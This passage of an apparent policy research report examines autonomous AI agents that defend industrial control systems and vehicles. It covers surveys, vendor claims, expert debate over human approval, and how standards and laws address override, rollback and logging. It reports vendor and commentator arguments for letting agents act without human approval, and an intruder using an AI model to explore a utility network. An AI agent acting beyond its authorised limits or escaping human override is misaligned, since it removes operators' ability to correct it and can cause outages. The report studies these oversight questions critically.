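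Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) defines agentic or autonomous AI as "AI that can take actions without step-by-step human instruction" and covers its use for any OT security function. An agent that gathers logs and writes an incident summary would count, even though it changes nothing on the network. The share of respondents who let AI contain intrusions by itself is therefore probably below the 5.0% reported for agentic AI in production. The press release gives no sample size, and the respondents were not a random sample, since they filled in an online form that offered early access to the results. Even a random sample of 300 people would leave a plausible range of 3% to 8% for the true figure for agentic AI in production.

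| What the software does | Evidence of use | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Detects intrusions at industrial sites | 33.8% of respondents use AI for threat detection, 31.5% for network monitoring (Nozomi Networks) | How much of this "AI" is fixed rules |
| Helps people choose a response | 24.5% use AI to support security centres, 22.2% for incident response and triage (Nozomi Networks) | Whether the AI only advises or also acts |
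| Contains intrusions in office networks | Suppliers sell it, and a fixed-rule tool stopped the wiper at the larger Polish plant | How many companies let it act alone |
| Acts on control equipment | Probably under 5.0% of respondents | Whether any of these agents can reach a controller |
| Acts in vehicles | Research prototypes such as REACT | How many production cars have anything similar |

The industrial figures cannot be applied to cars. Production cars contain automatic rules that can disconnect equipment. The CAN rule, for example, removes a unit after too many errors, but it responds to faults and does not look for intruders.

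A larger survey by the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, received answers from 696 practitioners. A third said they were deploying "AI or automation tools" to make up for possible staff shortages (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). That category includes simple scripts as well as learned agents. The most common investment, at 42%, was real-time detection of threats and anomalies. If the 42% refers only to the third who were deploying such tools, that is about 14% of all respondents.

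Advice from AI can also cause an outage if operators follow it without checking. The immediate concern is AI-generated alerts, risk scores and recommendations rather than autonomous control, according to *SME Questionnaire Form* (2026), an editorial brief from Industrial Cyber, a trade publication that co-sponsored the Takepoint survey. Rob Demain, who runs the security company e2e-assure, warns in IT Brief Australia that AI recommendations could override established manual safety checks.

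In the Takepoint survey, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. About 21% had agentic AI in a pilot or in production. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 9% were trying or running agentic AI without such a map, even if every organisation with a map was also using agentic AI. Some of those pilots may have no connection to physical equipment, but the operators have not formally checked.

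### Why the survey figures are hard to compare

In the Takepoint survey, 87.7% of respondents were at least planning to use AI for OT security. TrustedSec's *We've Seen This Movie*, a consultancy's blog post, cites an American analysis in which about 87% of manufacturing facilities had not meaningfully adopted AI at all. Both figures could be right, because they cover different groups and planning to use AI is a much lower bar than meaningful adoption.

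Definitions of AI also vary. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* discusses OT security alongside cameras that check product quality and vehicles that move goods around a factory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* defines AI broadly enough that a fixed alarm rule might arguably count. Two respondents with the same tool may therefore differ on whether to report it as AI. Surveys answered by security managers can also undercount AI use because, as TrustedSec describes, some plant engineers build and run their own models without telling the security department.

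Answers also depend on the respondent's job. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that every security leader who answered the SANS survey expected their plants to keep running if an attacker compromised the whole office network. Of these leaders, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage temporarily with manual controls. Only 15% of practitioners said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without central control, while 34% said they were partly capable and 40% did not know.

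The two groups answered different questions, and both sets of answers could be true of a plant that can run by hand for a day. SANS also cautions that its leadership sample is smaller. The practitioners' answers still matter for any plan to let an agent isolate a control room, because a wrong isolation could leave staff running the plant by hand. The leaders required plant managers and frontline staff to attend only 58% of their industrial cyber exercises, so many of the people who would have to run the plant by hand may never have practised it.

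The share of SANS respondents reporting an incident rose from 22% in 2025 to 34% in 2026. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, even though SANS's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) had only 330 respondents. A different mix of companies in the two surveys could explain part of it.

Surveys are weakest on the harm that defence agents themselves cause. Takepoint asked whether AI had brought a measurable benefit, but none of its 12 numbered questions asked whether AI had wrongly interrupted operations. Even a survey that did ask could easily miss the problem. Suppose 5% of 696 respondents, or about 35, each ran one agent, and each agent wrongly isolated equipment once every 28 years on average, roughly the rate at which a high-voltage circuit suffers a relay misoperation. The chance that none of the 35 had a case to report in a given year would be

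$$e^{-35/28} \approx 0.29$$

If respondents disclosed only half of the cases, the chance of hearing about none would rise to about 54%.

### What suppliers claim about automatic containment

Darktrace, a British security company, sells software that learns how a network normally behaves and can respond to departures from that pattern. According to Darktrace's *Three ways AI secures operational technology*, the response cuts off only anomalous or risky behaviour, so equipment keeps operating normally. Customers can set the response separately for each device, type of device or section of the network, and choose whether the software acts alone or waits for a person to confirm. A utility could use these settings to prevent the software from acting on relays and controllers.

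These are the supplier's own claims, and "only anomalous behaviour" describes the method without showing how accurate it is. Emergency switching after a storm is also anomalous, and blocking it could prolong a blackout.

Any accuracy figure is harder to interpret when customers exclude some equipment from autonomous action. If most customers let a product act only on office computers, a low rate of wrongful blocks across all customers is weak evidence of how it would affect a controller. A utility would need the number of wrongful blocks per site per year for each type of equipment, counting only the time when the software could act without confirmation.

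Darktrace's *How Conti ransomware took down operational technology* describes an attack that began as cryptocurrency mining and later became ransomware, at a customer with more than 3,000 devices across its office and industrial networks. Darktrace claims that its autonomous response would have stopped the attack in its earliest stages if the customer had deployed it in active mode. Nobody can test that claim, and the same article adds that "mere human attention" would have been enough. The case therefore supports responding promptly to alarms more than removing people from the response. It also shows that a company can run a supplier's detection software without letting it act, so sales figures would overstate the amount of autonomy in use.

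### The 2023 assessment and what has changed since

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, June 2023) is a joint assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, based on literature reviews, interviews and computational experiments. The researchers concluded that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber-defence system operationally. They called existing capabilities "rudimentary and incomplete" compared with what real networks would demand, and expected the technology to take years. They concentrated on reinforcement learning, so their conclusion does not necessarily conflict with the sale of simpler tools for automatic containment.

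Lohn and colleagues' main example is HermeticWiper, a data-destroying program that Russia launched just before its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Engineers analysed it and published ways to identify it within hours, yet it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month into the war. Lohn and colleagues use the case to argue that detection has to lead to action. It is less clear that human approval caused the delay, since a defence agent could also have failed on computers that never received the published information or that the attackers already controlled.

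They asked for policy guidance that would set thresholds for authorising agents, matching the required capability and trustworthiness to the risk of each decision. They suggested that the thresholds could resemble the levels of driving automation and vary with the threat. They also listed requirements for an operational system, including logs that people can audit, a way to redirect or stop the agent, and the ability to work in networks that differ from its training network.

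Since 2023, some organisations have moved from researching agents to using them, even if only some of the 5.0% in the Takepoint survey let an agent change anything. Language models have also given designers an alternative to reinforcement learning. Progress on thresholds has been slower. SecODD takes up the comparison with driving automation, but the limits that Yazdinejad and colleagues propose still lack values. Moving agents between networks also remains difficult.

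Attackers have changed more. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) describes an intruder who broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico in January 2026 and then used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. It cites the security company Dragos as saying that Claude helped the intruder identify an industrial gateway and a SCADA platform. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that advanced models would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months. These developments strengthen the case for faster defence but do not make defence agents more accurate.

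### Three positions on human approval

Some experts want agents to act without approval because attacks move too fast to wait for it. An article published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications and technology, says that a 20-minute approval window is "an eternity" against an autonomous attacker and calls for moving past the human-in-the-loop model. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article on national security, argues that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole cycle runs at human speed. Several people who hold this view have a commercial interest in it. Curt Aubley, who heads the security company Sevii, argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) that it is time to take AI "off the leash". Opie of Holocron Security says in BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security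 Models* (2026) that processes that take minutes or hours leave organisations persistently exposed.

An article in CyberScoop applies the argument to a town's water supply, warning that an AI-driven attack could manipulate valves and pumps in milliseconds, while a security centre might not recognise the anomaly for hours. Commands can arrive in milliseconds, but a large valve usually takes seconds or minutes to move. The hours in this example are also spent on detection, so removing the approval step would not shorten them. Slow detection is common, and respondents to the SANS survey detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours.

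A record of how long real attacks took to do harm after the first usable alarm would settle this argument. Requiring approval would be hard to defend if many attacks on equipment did their damage within 20 minutes. If most left several hours, as the Polish intrusions did, advocates of acting without approval would lose their main argument. Frequent wrongful isolations would also weaken their case. The CyberScoop article already calls for some restriction, in the form of "deterministic controls", or fixed rules, around the AI.

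Others would let agents act alone only within agreed limits. Jonathon Gordon of Takepoint Research expects the organisations that progress furthest to expand AI "without granting it more authority than their controls, evidence, and operating models can support". His firm is independent, but security suppliers helped pay for its survey. Seampoint's *Speed Is a Trap*, a company blog post, would let machines take reversible actions by themselves, such as blocking internet addresses, but would have a named executive answer for every irreversible action. Lohn and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also call for thresholds.

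The case for limiting agents to certain actions depends on whether those actions work and stay harmless. Trials in which attackers quickly got around a temporary block would be a reason to give agents more power. Operators would have reason to narrow the limits if permitted blocks cut off supply or attackers learned to trigger them.

A more cautious group wants a person to decide on anything that affects the physical process. In Palo Alto Networks' *AI in OT Security* (2024), Rodillas, an expert at the company, prefers giving human operators context and recommended actions over fully automated containment. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that the challenges are human ones "of trust and accountability and responsibility". Palo Alto Networks and GuidePoint both sell security products or services to industrial customers. The experts Alspach interviewed want plant staff to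 have a more central role in deciding how companies use AI, which is a weaker demand than human approval of every action. Steve Durbin, writing about security in general in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* (2026), says he is "extremely skeptical" of suppliers' promises of autonomous defence.

Comparing how operators and agents respond to the same alarms could change this group's view. The case for asking operators to approve isolations would be much stronger if they stopped most of the wrong ones, but if they approved nearly all of them, asking would add delay and prevent few outages.

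Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. The AFCEA article is about isolating a compromised server or revoking a software credential, while Rodillas discusses industrial control systems. A utility could reasonably follow AFCEA's advice in its billing department and Rodillas's in its substations.

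## What standards, laws and official guidance require

Regulators have not settled how much a defence agent may do without approval. Most rules for grids and vehicles predate such agents and cover them only through general requirements on control equipment, vehicle safety or AI. Researchers' proposals, such as the autonomy envelope of Yazdinejad and colleagues or the permissions in SecODD, have no legal force.

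Laws bind the companies they cover, but technical standards bind a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it to follow them. Official guidance is not binding, although a utility that ignored it might struggle to justify that choice after an outage.

### Official guidance on AI in control systems

In December 2025, the US cyber-security agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in five other countries published the most relevant guidance, a set of principles for using AI in operational technology (OT). The guidance is voluntary. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

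The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They don't specify whether cutting a substation's network link counts as active control. A cautious utility would assume it does, because the cut would leave operators without control of the equipment.

The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT because they can produce plausible but false information. Under this advice, a language model could still summarise alarms for an analyst, but it should not decide whether to isolate a substation if doing so could endanger people.

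Operators should also be able to return any AI-enabled process to ordinary automation or manual control, and should set performance and safety thresholds for doing so. The agencies want safety procedures and incident plans to cover how staff bypass or replace a failed AI system. They suggest no time limits for these steps.

The guidance's advice on network design would restrict an agent more than its advice on approval. It favours arrangements that send data out of operational technology (OT) without giving the AI system permanent access back in. An agent connected this way could monitor a substation but not restart a relay there, though it might still be able to close the firewall between the office network and OT. The guidance mentions autonomous defence only once, as an example of a system on the business network, and has no specific rules for it.

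The agencies' logging advice would help investigators. They ask operators to record the AI under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. The shared logins at NASA made this separation impossible. The agencies also ask operators to compare expected false positives with the base rate of true positives, as the earlier calculation did.

Guidance on AI agents in general followed in May 2026 from agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as these countries' first cyber-security guidance specifically on agentic AI. According to Digital Watch's *Joint cybersecurity agencies publish guidance on secure adoption of agentic AI*, it covers organisations' IT environments and focuses mainly on agents built on language models. A reinforcement-learning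 agent in a substation is therefore outside its main focus, though much of the advice would suit one.

TinyFish quotes the agencies as telling organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency. TechInformed reports that they also warn against giving agents broad access to critical systems and recommend starting with low-risk tasks. The preference for reversible actions is consistent with the earlier cost model.

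### Grid standards that already limit a defence agent

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Its part on system requirements, IEC 62443-3-3, prohibits security measures that harm the essential functions of a high-availability system, unless a risk assessment supports the measures. Essential functions include safety functions, control of the equipment, and the operator's ability to see and operate it.

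The standard also covers two situations that an agent could create. The system must not lock accounts that essential functions depend on, even temporarily. Essential functions must continue when a closed network boundary cuts off part of the system.

An agent that cuts a substation off from the control room could therefore break these rules even if every relay kept working. Staff at a plant could still see and operate the equipment through a local screen, but most distribution substations have nobody on site. The utility would then need a risk assessment that justifies losing the ability to see and operate the equipment. The standard sets no limit on how long that loss may last and no minimum probability of attack, so two utilities with similar substations could reach opposite conclusions.

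IEC 62443-3-3 requires a way to put outputs into a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. Engineers can use this requirement to define a safe state, but they have to choose the state themselves. At the highest of four security levels, the system must support approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect the process. The standard's explanatory text advises against requiring two approvals when an immediate response is needed, such as an emergency shutdown. The approval provision covers actions by human users, so it is only a rough model for an autonomous agent.

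NERC's standards are mandatory for companies that own or run the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada, but most distribution equipment is outside their scope. The standards require a company to authorise changes to the recorded configuration of protected devices, such as new software or newly opened network ports. It is unclear whether one standing authorisation could cover everything an agent might later change. The standards also require security logs and tested recovery plans for the more important systems. They do not require a person to approve blocking traffic or specify who must be able to override an agent.

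The reporting rules also have gaps. A company has one hour to report a cyber attack that compromises or disrupts a protected system, counted from when it identifies the attack as reportable. A wrongful isolation by the company's own agent arguably doesn't count, because there was no attack. Separate rules require the company to report when a staffed control centre completely loses monitoring or control for 30 minutes, and to notify the regional coordinator when certain monitoring and communication channels fail for that long. The 15-minute blocks in the earlier permission table would be too short to trigger either requirement.

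NERC's mandatory review of relay misoperations would probably also exclude an agent's errors, because it covers only protection that responds to electrical quantities. If an agent needlessly opened a breaker, the event might not be counted in the statistics that make the relay record useful.

### Vehicle rules

UN Regulation 155 makes cyber security a condition for approving new vehicle types in countries that apply it, including those of the EU. The United States and China are not part of this approval system, so the regulation did not apply to the driverless taxis in San Francisco and Wuhan.

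The regulation requires manufacturers to run a cyber-security management system, take measures to detect and prevent attacks on their vehicles, and keep data that lets experts analyse an attack. They must also respond to threats within a reasonable time, which the regulation does not define. It also does not specify whether software or a person should respond, or who may override the response. Manufacturers must report the results of their monitoring to the authorities at least once a year.

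UN Regulation 156, a companion text, covers software updates and comes closer to requiring rollback. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state. This would apply to a failed update of a defence agent, but not to a restart or isolation that the agent ordered.

ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary engineering standard that many manufacturers use to show that they meet Regulation 155. It requires them to analyse threats, rate the possible safety, financial, operational and privacy damage (the same four categories that REACT uses), and plan how to respond to incidents. It does not prescribe any particular technology or specify when a car may isolate one of its own control units. An engineer could treat the defence agent as another source of danger in the analysis, but the standard does not specifically require this.

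UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at level 3. The driver must be able to override the system through the steering wheel or pedals. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car begins to stop automatically, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request and braking no harder than 4 m/s². At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. An agent that isolates the driving computer would have to leave another system able to control the car for those last 9 seconds, or for all 19 to give the driver the full warning. The regulation allows the stop to begin immediately after a severe failure. The car must record severe failures and automatic stops, but it does not have to record whether a security response caused them.

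In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems for a vote by the responsible world forum that June. New UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so Regulation 157 would still be the binding text for level 3 driving in late 2026 even if the forum adopted the draft promptly. The draft requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it in service. The system is also expected to reach a minimal risk condition when it cannot continue.

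Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle. This person can deactivate the driving system at any time and approve unusual manoeuvres that the car proposes. Once the supervisor deactivates the system, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The car also must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, which offers some protection if an attacker takes over the supervisor's computer.

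The same German law requires the car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, without waiting for approval, if the radio link to its supervisor fails or someone gains unauthorised access to the link. An agent that blocked a suspicious mobile connection for even a minute could therefore force the car to stop, as a lost connection apparently did in Wuhan. However, the law expects the car to stop in the safest place it can. Manufacturers must immediately tell the authorities when they detect tampering with a vehicle or its radio link.

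### Whether the EU AI Act covers an agent that can isolate a substation

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components used to manage and operate road traffic and to supply electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

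Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action. An agent that acts alone could comply if someone can stop it and reverse its actions, but a response that takes milliseconds is over before anyone can stop it. The article sets no time limit for intervening.

These duties apply only if the agent is a safety component, and recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cyber security. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the same distinction. Their examples of exempt systems include an AI honeypot that identifies and neutralises threats in real time, so a security tool is not high-risk merely because it acts without approval. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also concludes that systems used solely for cyber security are outside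 this part of the Act.

A supplier could therefore argue that its agent only fights intruders. The draft also supports this argument by excluding components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, since an intruder is a third party. But the *Critical Infrastructure* page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website does not apply that exclusion consistently. Its examples of high-risk systems include AI cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site's perimeter, even though trespassers are third parties too.

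The software in the Service Desk's example of an exempt electricity system also does less than an agent that can isolate a substation. It monitors grid networks, alerts security staff and operates independently of the OT that controls the grid. An agent that cuts the link to a substation acts on its own alarms and directly affects OT.

The case for including such an agent is that its failure could endanger people or property. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a component still counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure can endanger them. A new paragraph in Article 6 confirms that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety qualify. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's summary, notes that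 a system can qualify through the failure criterion even if its provider never intended it to have a safety function.

Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. If a needless isolation could black out a hospital, the second test appears to cover the agent, whatever its supplier calls it. The Commission's draft supports the opposite reading, because its main criterion is whether the system directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Hardwired relays could therefore make an agent safer but also help its supplier argue that the high-risk rules do not apply.

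Under the approach in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), an agent would probably escape the high-risk rules if it can only cut communications and its supplier sells it purely for cyber security. An agent that can open breakers, or that must also keep voltage and frequency within limits, would probably be covered. The wording of the articles supports wider coverage than the draft does. According to the draft's general part, the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

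This boundary gives a supplier that wants to avoid the high-risk rules a reason to leave out checks on electrical measurements. An agent that makes these checks before it isolates anything is safer than one that reads only network traffic, but it is also harder to describe as software used solely for cyber security.

According to the European Commission, a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by adding human approval. It also cannot avoid it by splitting the agent into a detector and a separate program that acts, because the draft treats linked systems with a shared high-risk purpose as one system. However, the electricity category covers only companies that their government has officially identified as critical, so a small distribution company without that status could run the same agent outside the high-risk rules.

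The road-traffic category in the *EU AI Act* covers AI that manages roads, such as software that controls traffic lights. AI that forms part of a car comes under vehicle-approval law instead, and most of the Act's duties, including those in Article 14, do not apply to it directly. However, Article 109 requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle-approval rules. A defence agent in a car may therefore face similar duties later, but the Commission has yet to decide their form.

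Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that EU rules were "built for human operators and static software". Their main concern is attackers' agents, but the criticism partly applies to defensive agents too. A provider must classify its system by intended purpose before selling it, but an agent that chooses its own actions may later do something the provider did not expect. The second safety-component test partly answers this criticism because it is based on the consequences of failure.

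### When the EU rules apply

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act postponed its rules for high-risk AI. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including electricity supply and road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The article on vehicle-approval rules has applied since 27 July 2026.

The duties cover an agent already on the market or in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A utility that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years outside the rules. Whether retraining the agent on new attacks counts as a significant design change could matter a great deal, but the amended article does not address it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

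Even if the high-risk rules apply, some wrongful outages would not count as serious incidents. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment, but it covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible, so a four-hour blackout that injured nobody might not qualify. A provider must report a disruption that does qualify within two days.

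The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets cyber-security duties for important companies, could fill part of this gap. It requires most medium-sized and large electricity companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, whether or not they use AI. An incident need not involve an attacker under the directive, so the requirement could apply when a defence agent wrongly isolates equipment and seriously disrupts supply.

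### What the rules require, recommend or leave open

Most of these texts call for some form of logging, but none specifically requires a company to prove in advance that it can undo a mistaken security response. In the table, "unaddressed" means the text has no specific rule on the point for automated security actions.

| Text and status | Approval before action | Override | Rollback | Logging | Incident reporting |
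|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance on AI in OT (voluntary) | Recommended for active control | Recommended | Recommended: return to ordinary automation or manual control | Recommended | Voluntary sharing recommended |
| IEC 62443-3-3 (binding only through a law, regulator or contract) | Two-person approval at the highest level, for human users | Unaddressed | Recovery to a secure state required; undoing an agent's action unaddressed | Required | Unaddressed |
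| NERC standards (binding on the high-voltage grid) | Required for configuration changes; unaddressed for blocking traffic | Unaddressed | Recovery plans required; undoing an agent's action unaddressed | Required | Required for attacks and some long losses of control |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 (binding where countries apply them) | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Restoration or a safe state required after a failed update | Data for analysing attacks required | Required at least once a year |
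| ISO/SAE 21434 (voluntary) | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Response plan required; reports to authorities unaddressed |
| UN Regulation 157 (binding for level 3 lane keeping where countries apply it) | Unaddressed | Required for the driver | Unaddressed | Required for automatic stops and severe failures | Required for critical incidents |
| German Road Traffic Act (binding for driverless vehicles) | None needed to stop after a lost or hijacked link | Required for the technical supervisor | Unaddressed | Required | Required for tampering |
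| EU AI Act (binding from December 2027 if the grid agent is high-risk) | Unaddressed | Required | Ability to reverse outputs required where appropriate | Required | Required for serious incidents |
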